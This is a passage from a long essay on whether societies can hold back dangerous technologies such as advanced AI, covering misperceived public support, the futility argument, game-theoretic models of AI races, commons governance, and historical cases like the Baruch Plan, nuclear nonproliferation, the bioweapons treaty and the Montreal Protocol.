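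Politicians and officials make the same mistake, which matters more because they decide what to propose. Sevincer, Hostlowsky and colleagues (*Public support for climate action is underestimated in the German political domain*) surveyed 1,599 serving German politicians. Compared with polls of the public, politicians across all parties underestimated how willing voters were to accept climate taxes and laws. Fang, Ettinger and Innocenti (*United Nations Environment Assembly attendees underestimate public willingness to contribute*, 2025) found a similar error among 191 attendees of the 2024 assembly.

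Later research makes the finding look less dramatic. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) asked 3,653 people in 11 countries how many of their compatriots held various beliefs about climate change. People again underestimated how common pro-climate views were, by between 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. But as Geiger and colleagues note, people tend to underestimate large proportions and overestimate small ones on any subject, so part of the gap may not reflect pessimism about climate change. Telling people the true figures had almost no effect on what they were willing to do, although some earlier experiments in the United States were more encouraging.

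A bigger problem is that people don't always do what they say they would. Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* describes research in Germany and the United States that gave participants a chance to donate to the conservation charity WWF. In one survey, 37% said they were willing to donate, but only 4% did. Participants guessed that 23% of the others had donated, so they were far too optimistic about what people would do, even though they slightly underestimated what people would say. Answers to the Gallup question are still related to behaviour, since people in an American sample who said yes gave 43% more to a climate charity than those who said no. The poll is good evidence against the claim that hardly anyone would support a climate tax of 1% of income. But a campaigner can't conclude from the 69% figure that more than two-thirds of the world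 would tolerate such a tax, and the poll is poor evidence that it would survive an election.

### The futility thesis

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman examined two centuries of arguments against social reform and found three that kept recurring. The perversity thesis is that a reform will make the problem worse, the jeopardy thesis is that it will endanger something valuable people already have, and the futility thesis is that it will make no difference because deeper forces determine what happens. The Italian theorists Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto made the futility argument when European countries were extending the right to vote, claiming that a small elite would go on ruling anyway.

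Some people argue that restraining a technology is futile because someone will build it regardless. Grace quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of how scientists respond when a policymaker proposes to cut funding for a risky field. They say that if a technology is feasible, somebody will develop it whatever the policymaker's scruples, and that the more powerful it is expected to be, the surer we can be of this. "Feasible" here refers only to building the technology. Whether anyone could prevent or delay it is a separate question, and the scientists assume the answer is no.

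Hirschman complained that people usually declare a reform futile too soon, at the first sign that it isn't working and before anyone has had time to learn from the failure and correct it. He also found that reformers make a similar argument when they claim that history is on their side and that opposing them is futile.

Some measures really are futile, so recognising a futility argument doesn't refute it. A government that bans the export of a computer program already on thousands of foreign servers will achieve nothing, and a critic who points this out is right. The critic has shown how that ban would fail, whereas Bostrom's scientists appeal to a general tendency that is supposed to defeat every ban.

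Exposing the motive behind a claim doesn't refute it. Grace mentions several motives that might lead people to dismiss slowing AI. Some hope that advanced AI will arrive in time to extend their own lives. Others find the research fascinating, dislike being on the same side as the Luddites, or feel uncomfortable obstructing other people's work. These motives may explain why someone never looked hard for a way to slow AI, but they aren't evidence of whether one exists. Campaigners for a slowdown have motives too, such as wanting to feel that their work is not in vain.

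A motive can reduce the weight of a person's word. Suppose a chemical company says that nobody can find a substitute for its most profitable solvent. The company has an obvious reason to say so, but it may also know more about solvents than anyone else. If it offers only its own assurance, a regulator should ask someone independent. If it publishes tests of forty possible substitutes, other chemists can repeat them, whatever the company's motive.

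### Calling the impossible feasible

People who want to avert a danger are prone to the opposite mistakes. Southwood says theories that demand the infeasible seem to involve wishful thinking, and quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit's complaint that they read like "manuals for how God ought to have ordained the order of things". Such theories can also do great harm. Southwood cites the failed Marxist experiments of the twentieth century, in which political ideals were no longer based on credible assumptions about institutions and what motivates people.

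Wishful thinkers about technology often reason that because a ban is necessary, there must be some way to enforce it. The opposite mistake is to judge a policy infeasible because it is wrong. Supporters of a ban may also say they see no obstacle that can't be overcome when they haven't looked for one, which is no better than saying there is no solution because one doesn't know of any.

Even people with a detailed plan tend to underestimate how long it will take, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. In 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested it by asking psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students expected to take 34 days on average but took 56, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted. Large engineering projects can also run late. The French electricity company EDF began building a nuclear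 reactor at Flamanville in 2007 and planned to finish in 2012, but the reactor first supplied power to the grid in December 2024. Comparing a plan with similar projects often gives a better estimate than examining its details. The error is especially serious for plans to avert a risk. A reactor is still useful if it is finished twelve years late, but a dangerous technology may have spread everywhere by the time inspectors arrive.

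A plan may also be free of contradictions and still not work. Southwood distinguishes whether an institution is internally consistent from whether it is workable in practice, and mentions the political scientist Robert Dahl's "back-of-the-envelope" refutation of direct democracy. Such a calculation might consider an assembly in which every citizen may speak. The idea is consistent, but if 10,000 citizens attend and each speaks for ten minutes, one debate will take 208 eight-hour days.

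Nielsen has a similar worry about elaborate schemes for making AI safe. He compares them to a soup with 123 ingredients that becomes deadly if the cook gets any amount wrong by more than 1%. The soup is safe if the cook follows the recipe. But if the cook has a 99% chance of getting each ingredient right, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of a safe soup is 0.99¹²³, or about 29%. An international agreement that depends on dozens of governments each doing exactly what it promised has the same weakness, unless it can survive a few failures.

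There appears to be no study that counts how often people wrongly call proposals infeasible or wrongly call them feasible, so nobody knows which error is more common. The experiments suggest that it depends on what people are judging. The students were too optimistic about their own work, while people in all 125 countries were too pessimistic about what their fellow citizens would say they were willing to give. Someone with both tendencies would overestimate the chances of a project their own team could carry out and underestimate the chances of one that needed strangers to cooperate. Grace noticed a similar double standard among people worried about AI.

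It is hard to tell from history whether people more often mistake the difficult for the impossible or the reverse. Attempts at something infeasible usually fail in public, but when people wrongly dismiss something as infeasible, they don't try it, so there is usually no evidence that it would have worked. The exceptions are cases in which somebody ignored the pessimists and succeeded, and people enjoy retelling those so much that they may seem more common than they are.

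## Do competition and profit make restraint impossible?

People who think a dangerous technology can't be stopped often argue that whoever builds it first will grow rich or powerful, so someone will build it whatever others decide. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps to work out when profit and competition would prevent restraint.

### From "it can be built" to "it will be built"

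The futility argument that Bostrom's scientists made against a cut in research funding, which he described in *Superintelligence* (2014), has five steps:

1. The technology is possible.
2. It would be powerful or profitable, so somebody, somewhere, will want to build it.
3. Nobody can stop everyone who wants to build it.
4. It will therefore arrive about as soon as it would have done without any restraint.
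5. So restraint does nothing to reduce the danger.

Even if engineers can build a technology, people may not want it. Grace points out that nobody builds machines that spread caviar on roads, because they would be useless. She argues that an AI that would probably destroy the world when given a task is at least as useless to its owner. People might still build one by mistake, or because the harm would come late and they badly want a scientific triumph, but that is different from everyone having an economic incentive to build it.

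Wanting a technology is also different from being able to build it. Many people might like to own a nuclear weapon, but very few can obtain the uranium. The third step is therefore much more plausible for a computer program than for a bomb.

The claim about timing is the weakest. Suppose five laboratories work independently on a technology and each has a 10% chance of succeeding in any year. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, so the average wait is about 2.4 years. If one laboratory withdraws, the yearly chance falls to 34% and the average wait rises to 2.9 years, a delay of five or six months unless the others speed up to take its place. That may be too short to matter, but the delay grows as more laboratories withdraw.

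In the same book, Bostrom remarked that scientists almost never use the futility argument when someone proposes to increase their funding. If cutting a budget cannot slow a technology down because others will do the work anyway, increasing it should not speed the technology up either.

### The completion conjecture

Some people defend the futility argument by appealing to the long run. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the "technological completion conjecture", which is that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He expected researchers to reach even neglected capabilities, either by an indirect route or because general progress would make them so easy that a tiny effort would succeed.

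Bostrom repeated the conjecture in *Superintelligence*, and others have repeated it less carefully. The summary in the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* drops the words "important" and "basic", so the conjecture then covers every capability the laws of physics allow. Even Bostrom's version supports the futility argument much less than people may think.

The conjecture applies only if development does not effectively cease. A war, an engineered plague, or the technology under discussion could end development, so someone arguing about a risk of extinction can't assume it will continue.

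Bostrom's conjecture also doesn't specify when capabilities will arrive or in what order. He accepts that research funding choices may bring some capabilities sooner, and the order may matter as much as the date. A dangerous virus that anyone can make would do far less harm if laboratories had already learned to produce a vaccine within days.

The conjecture is about capabilities, and there may be several ways to obtain the same one. People could keep the ability to cool food while giving up a refrigerant that damages the atmosphere. Bostrom also notes that having a capability doesn't mean using it.

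The conjecture also cannot prove that a permanent ban would fail. Bostrom describes two ways it could be false. Some capability might be so difficult that people never manage to develop it, or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed. A permanently successful ban would be an example of the second, so anyone who cites the conjecture to show that such a ban is impossible is assuming what they set out to prove.

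*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's essay *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955). He argued that the parts of technology are so intertwined that in the long run nobody could block one harmful kind without ending all technological progress. He wrote that attempts to keep military science secret had succeeded for "perhaps half a decade", and he expected any separation of useful from harmful subjects to break down within ten years. Even if he was right, five or ten years may be long enough to develop a defence, so his estimates are a poor reason to call a temporary delay futile.

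### How competition selects technologies

Bostrom's conjecture describes where technology ends up but not what pushes it there. The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Scholars who study single inventions closely tend to conclude that people choose which technologies to develop, while those who compare whole centuries tend to see trends that nobody chose, such as faster transport and greater energy use. Dafoe argued that both can be right at their own scale, because people may be free to make a choice that competition later forces them to abandon.

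Dafoe explained how this works in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. When a new technology appears, many groups can ignore it. But if one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose their resources to that group. In Dafoe's words, technology merely opens the door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Britain, for instance, preferred local control and kept its local power stations until they became too expensive, then adopted a national grid. Competition can have this effect without a war or bankruptcy, because leaders who fear one will often adopt the technology in advance.

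The pressure is strong only when the technology gives its users an advantage over people who do without it and groups can take resources from one another. Dafoe's main example is Japan, whose rulers gave up firearms for about two centuries, until American steamships with cannon arrived in 1853. Japan could hold out partly because the sea made it hard to invade. Dafoe concludes that competition limited how long Japan's choice could last. That seems right, but a government that could delay a dangerous technology for even a tenth as long might well consider the risk averted. Dafoe also accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although warnings about falling behind an adversary are still very influential in politics.

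Competition can also favour things that ruin the winners. In the same interview, Dafoe notes that a society may beat its rivals and still fail because its environment cannot sustain its way of life. So competition could push countries to adopt a technology that brings a quick advantage and a delayed disaster. It gives them no reason to adopt one that would destroy them at once, though they might do so by mistake. And if all the strongest countries give up a technology together, none falls behind the others, so this mechanism is no argument against an agreement that includes them all.

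People disagree about how much choice competition leaves. The essay *No True Scotland* collects cases of premodern societies whose technologies diverged in surprising ways, and argues that more paths were open than people naively assume. It also considers whether such cases are relevant to modern technology. Dafoe thinks people often overstate how much early choices matter, because some technologies simply worked better than their alternatives. Neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI, show how hard it can be to change when a technology arrives. Researchers had the main ideas long before computers were cheap enough to use them. Once computing was cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, so somebody would probably have made the breakthroughs soon afterwards.

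### A race that might kill the winner

People often describe competition over a dangerous technology as an arms race. Grace treats an arms race as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. She changes one feature of the game at a time to find out whether a race to build dangerous AI has the same structure.

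In her basic game, two players each decide whether to build or to pass. Building costs 1 unit. If only one player builds, that player takes 10 units from the other. Grace then adds the possibility that building destroys everything. Let p be the probability that, if anyone builds, both players lose 10 and nobody wins anything. The average payoffs are:

- Both pass: 0 each.
- A lone builder: −1 + 10(1 − p) − 10p = 9 − 20p.
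- A player who passes while the other builds: −10(1 − p) − 10p = −10.
- Both build: −1 − 10p each.

The player who passes loses 10 either way, to the winner or in the disaster.

If the other player passes, building is better when 9 − 20p is greater than 0, which means that p is below 0.45. If the other player builds, building is better when −1 − 10p is greater than −10, which means that p is below 0.9. There are therefore three different games:

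| Chance of disaster (p) | Best choice | Type of game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.45 | Build, whatever the other does | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Between 0.45 and 0.9 | Do what the other does | Assurance game |
| Above 0.9 | Pass, whatever the other does | No reason to race |

In an assurance game, each player prefers to cooperate if the other will, and to defect if the other will not. If cooperating means not building a technology, the game has two equilibria, one in which both players build and one in which neither does. In either case, neither player can do better by changing its choice alone.

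Grace works through the cases where p is 0, 0.5 and 1, and calls the last one a "suicide race". She stresses that the numbers are made up, since the loss from human extinction would obviously be more than ten times the cost of building an AI. The thresholds of 0.45 and 0.9 are therefore not real-world estimates. The game shows that large gains for the winner and a rival who might build first are not enough to make racing the best choice, because that also depends on how dangerous the players think the technology is.

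When the danger is very high, people may need little more than good information to hold back. Grace observes that almost nobody in the world eats sand, even without a treaty, because hardly anyone wants to. When the danger is moderate, restraint is more like a custom. Many people find Victorian clothes more beautiful than modern ones, but they don't wear them in the street because nobody else does.

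Customs can break down when people stop trusting one another. Suppose p is 0.5, and you think there is a probability q that the other player will build. Passing gives you −10q on average. Building gives you −1 if the other player passes and −6 if they build, which averages −1 − 5q. Building is better when −1 − 5q > −10q, which means q > 0.2. So a player who thinks there is only a 25% chance that the rival will build does better by building, even though both would be better off if neither did. The threshold rises as the technology gets more dangerous, to 50% at p = 0.6 and about 71% at p = 0.7.

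The belief that restraint is futile can be self-fulfilling, because officials who keep hearing that the other side is bound to build will conclude that they had better build first. The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, quoted in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), wrote that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". The same article describes how Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, which warned that a new kind of bomb might be possible, led to the American atomic bomb project. The project aimed to beat Germany to the bomb, but Germany never made a sustained effort to build one.

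### Threatening to retaliate

If p is 0, two players who meet only once will both build. If they meet repeatedly, each can threaten to retaliate. Suppose each player passes until the other builds, and from then on always builds.

A player who keeps to this arrangement gets 0 in every round. One who breaks it gains 9 in the first round and then loses 1 in every later round, because both players now build. How much the later losses matter depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit in the next round. If δ is 0.8, a loss of 1 in the next round counts as a loss of 0.8 now. The total from breaking the arrangement is

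9 − δ − δ² − δ³ − … = 9 − δ/(1 − δ).

This is zero or less when δ is at least 0.9. If a round lasts a year, players who value next year's results at least 90% as much as this year's can sustain restraint forever, even though building is the better choice in any single round. A president who expects to leave office soon and doesn't care what happens afterwards would not meet this condition.

Retaliation can't deter a country that would conquer its rival in the first round, because it would keep its 9 units and nobody would be left to punish it. Even a chance of final victory weakens the threat. If a lone builder has a 50% chance of ending the game at once, with no gains or losses after that, δ must be at least 18/19, or about 0.95, for restraint to hold.

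Some people expect the first superintelligent AI to give its owner lasting control over everyone else. If it did, threats to retaliate later would deter nobody. But in a single round, players can both pass without such threats if they both believe that p is above 0.45 and trust each other enough. The argument that restraint must fail because the winner takes everything is therefore strongest when the players think the technology is fairly safe.

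### What happens when the game is more realistic

Real players don't agree on p, the chance of disaster. Suppose Country A puts it at 60% and Country B at 20%. B will build whether or not A does. Once A realises this, its best choice is to build as well, because it expects to lose 7 by building and 10 by passing. A therefore joins a race that it thinks will probably kill everyone. One optimist is enough to start the race. Persuading B that the technology is dangerous might help, but persuading A accomplishes nothing.

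More players make restraint harder. Suppose p is 0.5, you have ten rivals instead of one, and the payoffs depend only on whether at least one of them builds. Building becomes your best choice once the chance that at least one rival builds reaches about 20%. If the rivals decide independently, this happens when each has a 2.2% chance of building, since 1 − 0.978¹⁰ is about 20%. A larger group is also more likely to include someone who badly underestimates the danger.

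Building in secret weakens the threat of retaliation. If a player who cheats can take the 9 units for five rounds before the other player finds out why it is losing, the minimum δ rises from 0.9 to about 0.98. Inspections can help even if they are far from perfect. In the one-round game with p at 0.5, passing becomes the better choice if inspections lower your estimate of the chance that the rival is building from 30% to 10%.

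The payoffs also vary from one technology to another. This table shows what happens when one of them changes and the others stay the same:

| Change to the game | If the rival passes, building is better when p is below | If the rival builds, building is better when p is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| A lone builder gains 100 instead of 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Each player loses only 2 in a disaster | 0.75 | 0.90 |
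| The rival's victory costs you 3 instead of 10 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A very large profit can turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, as the second row shows. So it is reasonable to worry about profit, but people who raise this worry have to show that the profit is large compared with what the builder stands to lose.

A builder who ignores other people's losses is more willing to take risks. The owners of a factory that might poison a river could lose their investment, while people downstream could lose their lives. A law that makes the owners pay for the damage would bring their losses closer to the total harm. A disaster that kills everyone would also kill the builder, so even a completely selfish builder has a reason to be careful. That reason is much weaker if the builder expects to die before the disaster happens.

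The best choice also depends on how much a player fears the rival's victory. In a dialogue Grace reconstructs from conversations with friends, one side argues that racing is worthwhile even if it will probably end in death, because who is in control matters enormously in the few futures where people survive. She answers that if a foreign country managed to build a safe superintelligent AI, its people would probably have a similar chance of creating a good future. If you agree with her, passing becomes the best choice at a lower level of danger, as the last row shows.

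Grace also built a more complicated model, in which two players divide their effort between making AI safe and being first. In one example, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of destroying everything and a further 7% chance of locking the world into a mediocre state. Your opponent puts all its effort into being first and is a little more likely than you to misuse a victory. Half of your safety work also helps your opponent. If you put all your effort into safety, your chance of winning falls from 50% to zero. Grace found that you should still work only on safety, contrary to what many people would say, because making your opponent's AI much safer is worth more than having an even chance of building an unsafe one yourself. This reason to give up the race depends on your opponent using your research. Grace says her models probably aren't very good, and uses them only to argue that it is far from obvious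 whether one should go faster or slower.

All the simple games leave out the benefits that new technologies often bring to people other than the builder, and these benefits favour building. If success also gave each player 5 units, say by curing diseases, two players who both built would get 4 − 15p each. When p is below about 0.27, that is better than the 0 they would get if both passed. Both would then prefer that both build, so their failure to hold back would not be a failure of coordination.

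### Herders, fishers and states

The best-known argument that self-interest leads to ruin is *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), by the ecologist Garrett Hardin. He imagined a pasture open to all, where each herder decides how many animals to keep. Suppose there are ten herders, and one extra cow earns its owner 1 unit but does 2 units of damage to the grass, a loss all ten share equally. The owner gains 0.8 and the other nine lose 0.2 each. Every herder has a reason to add a cow, but if they all do, each ends up 1 unit worse off.

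Hardin believed restraint was possible, although people sometimes cite him to show that it isn't. He thought that appeals to conscience would fail, and recommended private ownership or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and laws.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people can often do this for themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had managed pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals, some for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the common pasture than they could feed through the winter. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers drew lots for the fishing spots and moved to the next spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. Each fisher had good reason to watch for intruders at the spot assigned to him that day.

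Ostrom also studied failures, including other Turkish fisheries, at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir. The successful groups usually had clear rules about who belonged, let members help make the rules, watched for cheating, and punished a first offence lightly and repeated ones more severely. Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner also found in *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992) that players in laboratory games restrained themselves much more when they could talk to each other, although nothing made them keep their promises.

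These cases refute the claim that people who share a resource always destroy it. We can't infer from them how often people succeed, since Ostrom chose many of them because they had lasted. How far they apply to states is also uncertain. The communities she studied in detail had between 50 and 15,000 members, who mostly lived near one another and could see what their neighbours were doing. In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), Ostrom and four colleagues listed reasons why global problems are harder. There are more people and more cultures, change is faster, and states generally aren't bound by a treaty unless they agree to it. There is also only one globe to experiment with, so people can't learn from successes elsewhere, as a local community that fails can.

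States may have an easier task than villagers in one respect. If only four countries can make a technology, as in the pesticide example, they are a smaller group than almost any village, and they will deal with one another for decades. The more serious difficulty is that a single violation could do far more harm. One extra cow does little damage to a pasture, so villagers can start with a small fine and see whether it works. If one hidden laboratory could cause a catastrophe, states might have no chance to try a harsher penalty after the first violation. Ostrom's results are therefore more encouraging for technologies that do harm gradually, such as those that pollute, than for those that could do it all at once.

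### What incentives can prove

In an equilibrium where everyone builds, no player would gain by stopping alone. This matters to a company or country deciding what to do by itself. But the result assumes that the others keep building and that the payoffs stay the same, and treaties and laws are attempts to change both.

Suppose p is 0, so that building is the best choice whatever the other player does. If an authority fined every builder a little over 9 units, passing would become the best choice whatever the other player did. If the authority caught only half the builders, the fine would have to exceed 18 units. It couldn't collect that much, because each player has only 10 units to lose, so it would have to improve its inspections. A government can inspect and fine companies this way. Countries have no authority above them, so they have to punish one another, and they may not want to accept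 what they would lose by doing so.

Evidence that a technology is profitable may show that governments are unwilling to try restraint, or that they would be tempted to cheat after agreeing to it. Only the temptation to cheat lowers the chance that an attempt would succeed. How much it does so also depends on how likely inspectors are to catch cheating and what would happen to a government that was caught.

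The argument that restraint is futile is therefore strongest when many people can build the technology, they can build it in secret, they expect to gain far more than they could lose, and the first success can't be reversed. Whether a technology meets these conditions is a question of fact. A harmful computer program that a student can write at home and release on the internet may meet all four. A bomb that requires a plutonium reactor does not meet the first, and it is unlikely to meet the second because reactors are large and give off a lot of heat.

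## What does the historical record of restraint show?

Game theory can identify when a government or company would have reason to hold back from a dangerous technology. At least two research projects have collected historical examples to find out whether governments and companies have actually held back.

### Two catalogues

Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, compiled the longer list. *Paths Untaken* (Maas 2022) defines restraint as a decision to hold back indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. The list also includes technologies that merely arrived late, which fall outside this definition. In online comments about the project, Maas put the total at about 160 candidate cases, said that many needed much more research, and called the grades for the strength of restraint in each case subjective.

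The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", radioactive material for scattering over an enemy. Other technologies came late without anyone making a decision about danger. People had been weaving for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. English inventors and investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Like penicillin, these inventions arrived late although people had plenty of use for them, but their lateness doesn't show that anyone can delay a technology on purpose.

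AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, uses a stricter criterion. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but chose not to pursue it because of concerns about harm that would not directly affect them. The sawmills don't qualify, and neither does a country that gives up a weapon only because it fears destroying itself. Giving up the weapon is still restraint, but probably an easier kind.

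The group's researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three cases. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what the world lost in each:

- Geoengineering, in this case spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth: $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of this century.
- Nuclear power, in countries that restricted it: $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year.
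- Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers: $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic.

If these estimates are even roughly right, some of this restraint was a terrible mistake, so the fact that people can hold back from a technology doesn't mean they should.

The estimates also exaggerate how tempting the technologies were, because most of the benefit would have gone to the public. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), Rick Korzekwa doubts that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more from having a vaccine two months earlier. He can't tell whether the temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

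A case is good evidence for restraint only if the people who held back wanted the technology, could have had it, and gave it up because of its dangers. Five well-documented cases meet these conditions to very different degrees.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal advised the government that no ban could give security if it relied on inspectors to police each country's nuclear programme, because a country could use civilian plants and materials to make bombs. The committee proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants.

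President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added that countries breaking the rules should face punishment that no Security Council member could veto. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the system of control was working.

Within days, the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months, and then discuss controls. It also refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

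The Baruch Plan neither prevented nor delayed the arms race. The Soviet Union badly wanted the bomb and was able to build one, with some help from spies. It is harder to say whether any plan could have worked. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers tend to draw cautionary lessons from the failure, including that rivals are unlikely to think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. Baruch's plan would have let the Americans keep their knowledge of how to build a bomb while the Soviets promised not to acquire it.

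A fairer offer might have failed too. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and it is hard to imagine him letting foreigners run Soviet uranium plants. But the United States never made a fairer offer, so the episode shows only that this plan failed. The same review cites a more hopeful reading by Zaidi and Dafoe, who describe the period just after the war as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race.

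### Kennedy's warning

By March 1963 there were four nuclear powers, and talks on a nuclear test ban had dragged on for years. At *The President's News Conference* (1963), a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a test ban agreement. Kennedy said that his hopes were "somewhat dimmed", but he was "haunted by the feeling" that without an agreement there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then spoke of a possible 25 during the 1970s.

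Nine states have nuclear weapons today, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Kennedy gave his figures as a warning of what might happen if the test-ban talks failed, though people often cite them as a failed prediction. In August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban all nuclear tests except underground ones. This was only part of what Kennedy wanted, so it is hard to say whether the talks failed in the sense he meant.

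Governments did much more to stop the bomb from spreading. In 1968 they opened for signature a treaty in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. Countries that sold nuclear equipment restricted what they exported. The United States protected many of its allies with its own nuclear weapons, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop work that could have led to a bomb. The Acheson–Lilienthal committee was right that inspections could not remove the danger of nuclear war, but inspections have helped limit the number of countries that could start one.

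Countries began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, according to Maas. If that count includes the nine present nuclear powers, 71% to 76% of the programmes ended without a lasting arsenal. But they ended for different reasons. Sweden had the scientists and industry to build a bomb and decided against it in the 1960s. South Africa built six and dismantled them. Libya bought equipment for years without getting close to a weapon, and war and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's programme. Other countries, especially those under American protection, may never have wanted a bomb very much.

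Governments were also lucky that a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large, expensive plants to produce. If people could have made a bomb from materials sold in any hardware shop, the same treaty would probably have achieved very little.

Six more countries, including South Africa, have built nuclear weapons since Kennedy spoke, but because of governments' efforts that is very probably fewer than would have otherwise. Governments have also cut the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to an estimated 12,187 in January 2026. SIPRI expects the total to start rising again, because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly and countries are deploying new ones faster.

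The most powerful bomb ever exploded was a Soviet one in 1961, and in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger gives test bans some of the credit for that limit. But the reason may be less restraint than that larger bombs weren't very useful. As missiles became more accurate, armies could destroy their targets with smaller warheads and had little use for enormous ones.

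### The treaty against biological weapons

When Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968, a common objection was that nobody could verify it, because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons. Governments went ahead anyway. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for a treaty. In 1972 countries began to sign the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids them to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. It took effect in 1975 and made no provision for routine inspections.

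The American decision was an act of restraint, since field trials in the 1960s had suggested that the weapons could kill people over large areas. But it was not a great sacrifice. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies, and some officials feared that perfecting a cheap alternative would help poorer countries threaten it.

The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and signed the same treaty. It then secretly expanded its biological programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian enterprise. Tens of thousands of people worked on weapons based on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists believed them. Many more people might have died if the wind had blown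 towards the city centre.

The programme stayed secret until one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, seventeen years after the treaty took effect. Korzekwa calls the programme the best example of a government secretly doing something that is widely thought unethical.

Heninger notes that no country openly has a biological weapons programme today. The Biological Weapons Convention is probably part of the reason, and it may also have reduced the number of secret programmes, though nobody can count those. It did not prevent the largest one, which was run by the Soviet Union. The Soviet programme is strong evidence that a government may break a promise if it expects nobody to check, but much weaker evidence about treaties with inspections, since this one had none.

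### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers replied that the theory was unproven and that many uses of CFCs had no adequate substitute. The United States banned the gases in most spray cans in 1978, but industry kept finding other uses for them.

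The claim that CFCs had no substitutes depended on what people would pay. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, cut back its search for alternatives in the early 1980s, when further regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The lack of substitutes was therefore a soft constraint that governments could remove by restricting CFCs.

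By then, British scientists had discovered that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. In 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century and gave developing countries ten more years. Members later strengthened this to a complete phase-out, by 1996 for industrial countries and 2010 for the rest, and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for it.

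The Protocol also forbade members to trade CFCs with countries that had not joined. A country that stayed out to sell CFCs would lose customers each time another country joined, and one that relied on imports would lose suppliers. Joining became more attractive as membership grew, much as in an assurance game, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

In their 2022 assessment, the scientists who advise the Protocol's members expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. In 2009, a team led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated what would have happened if CFC use had kept growing, and found that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065. The Protocol prevented most of the harm that was still to come, but it was too late to prevent all of it, and the hole over Antarctica still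 opens each year.

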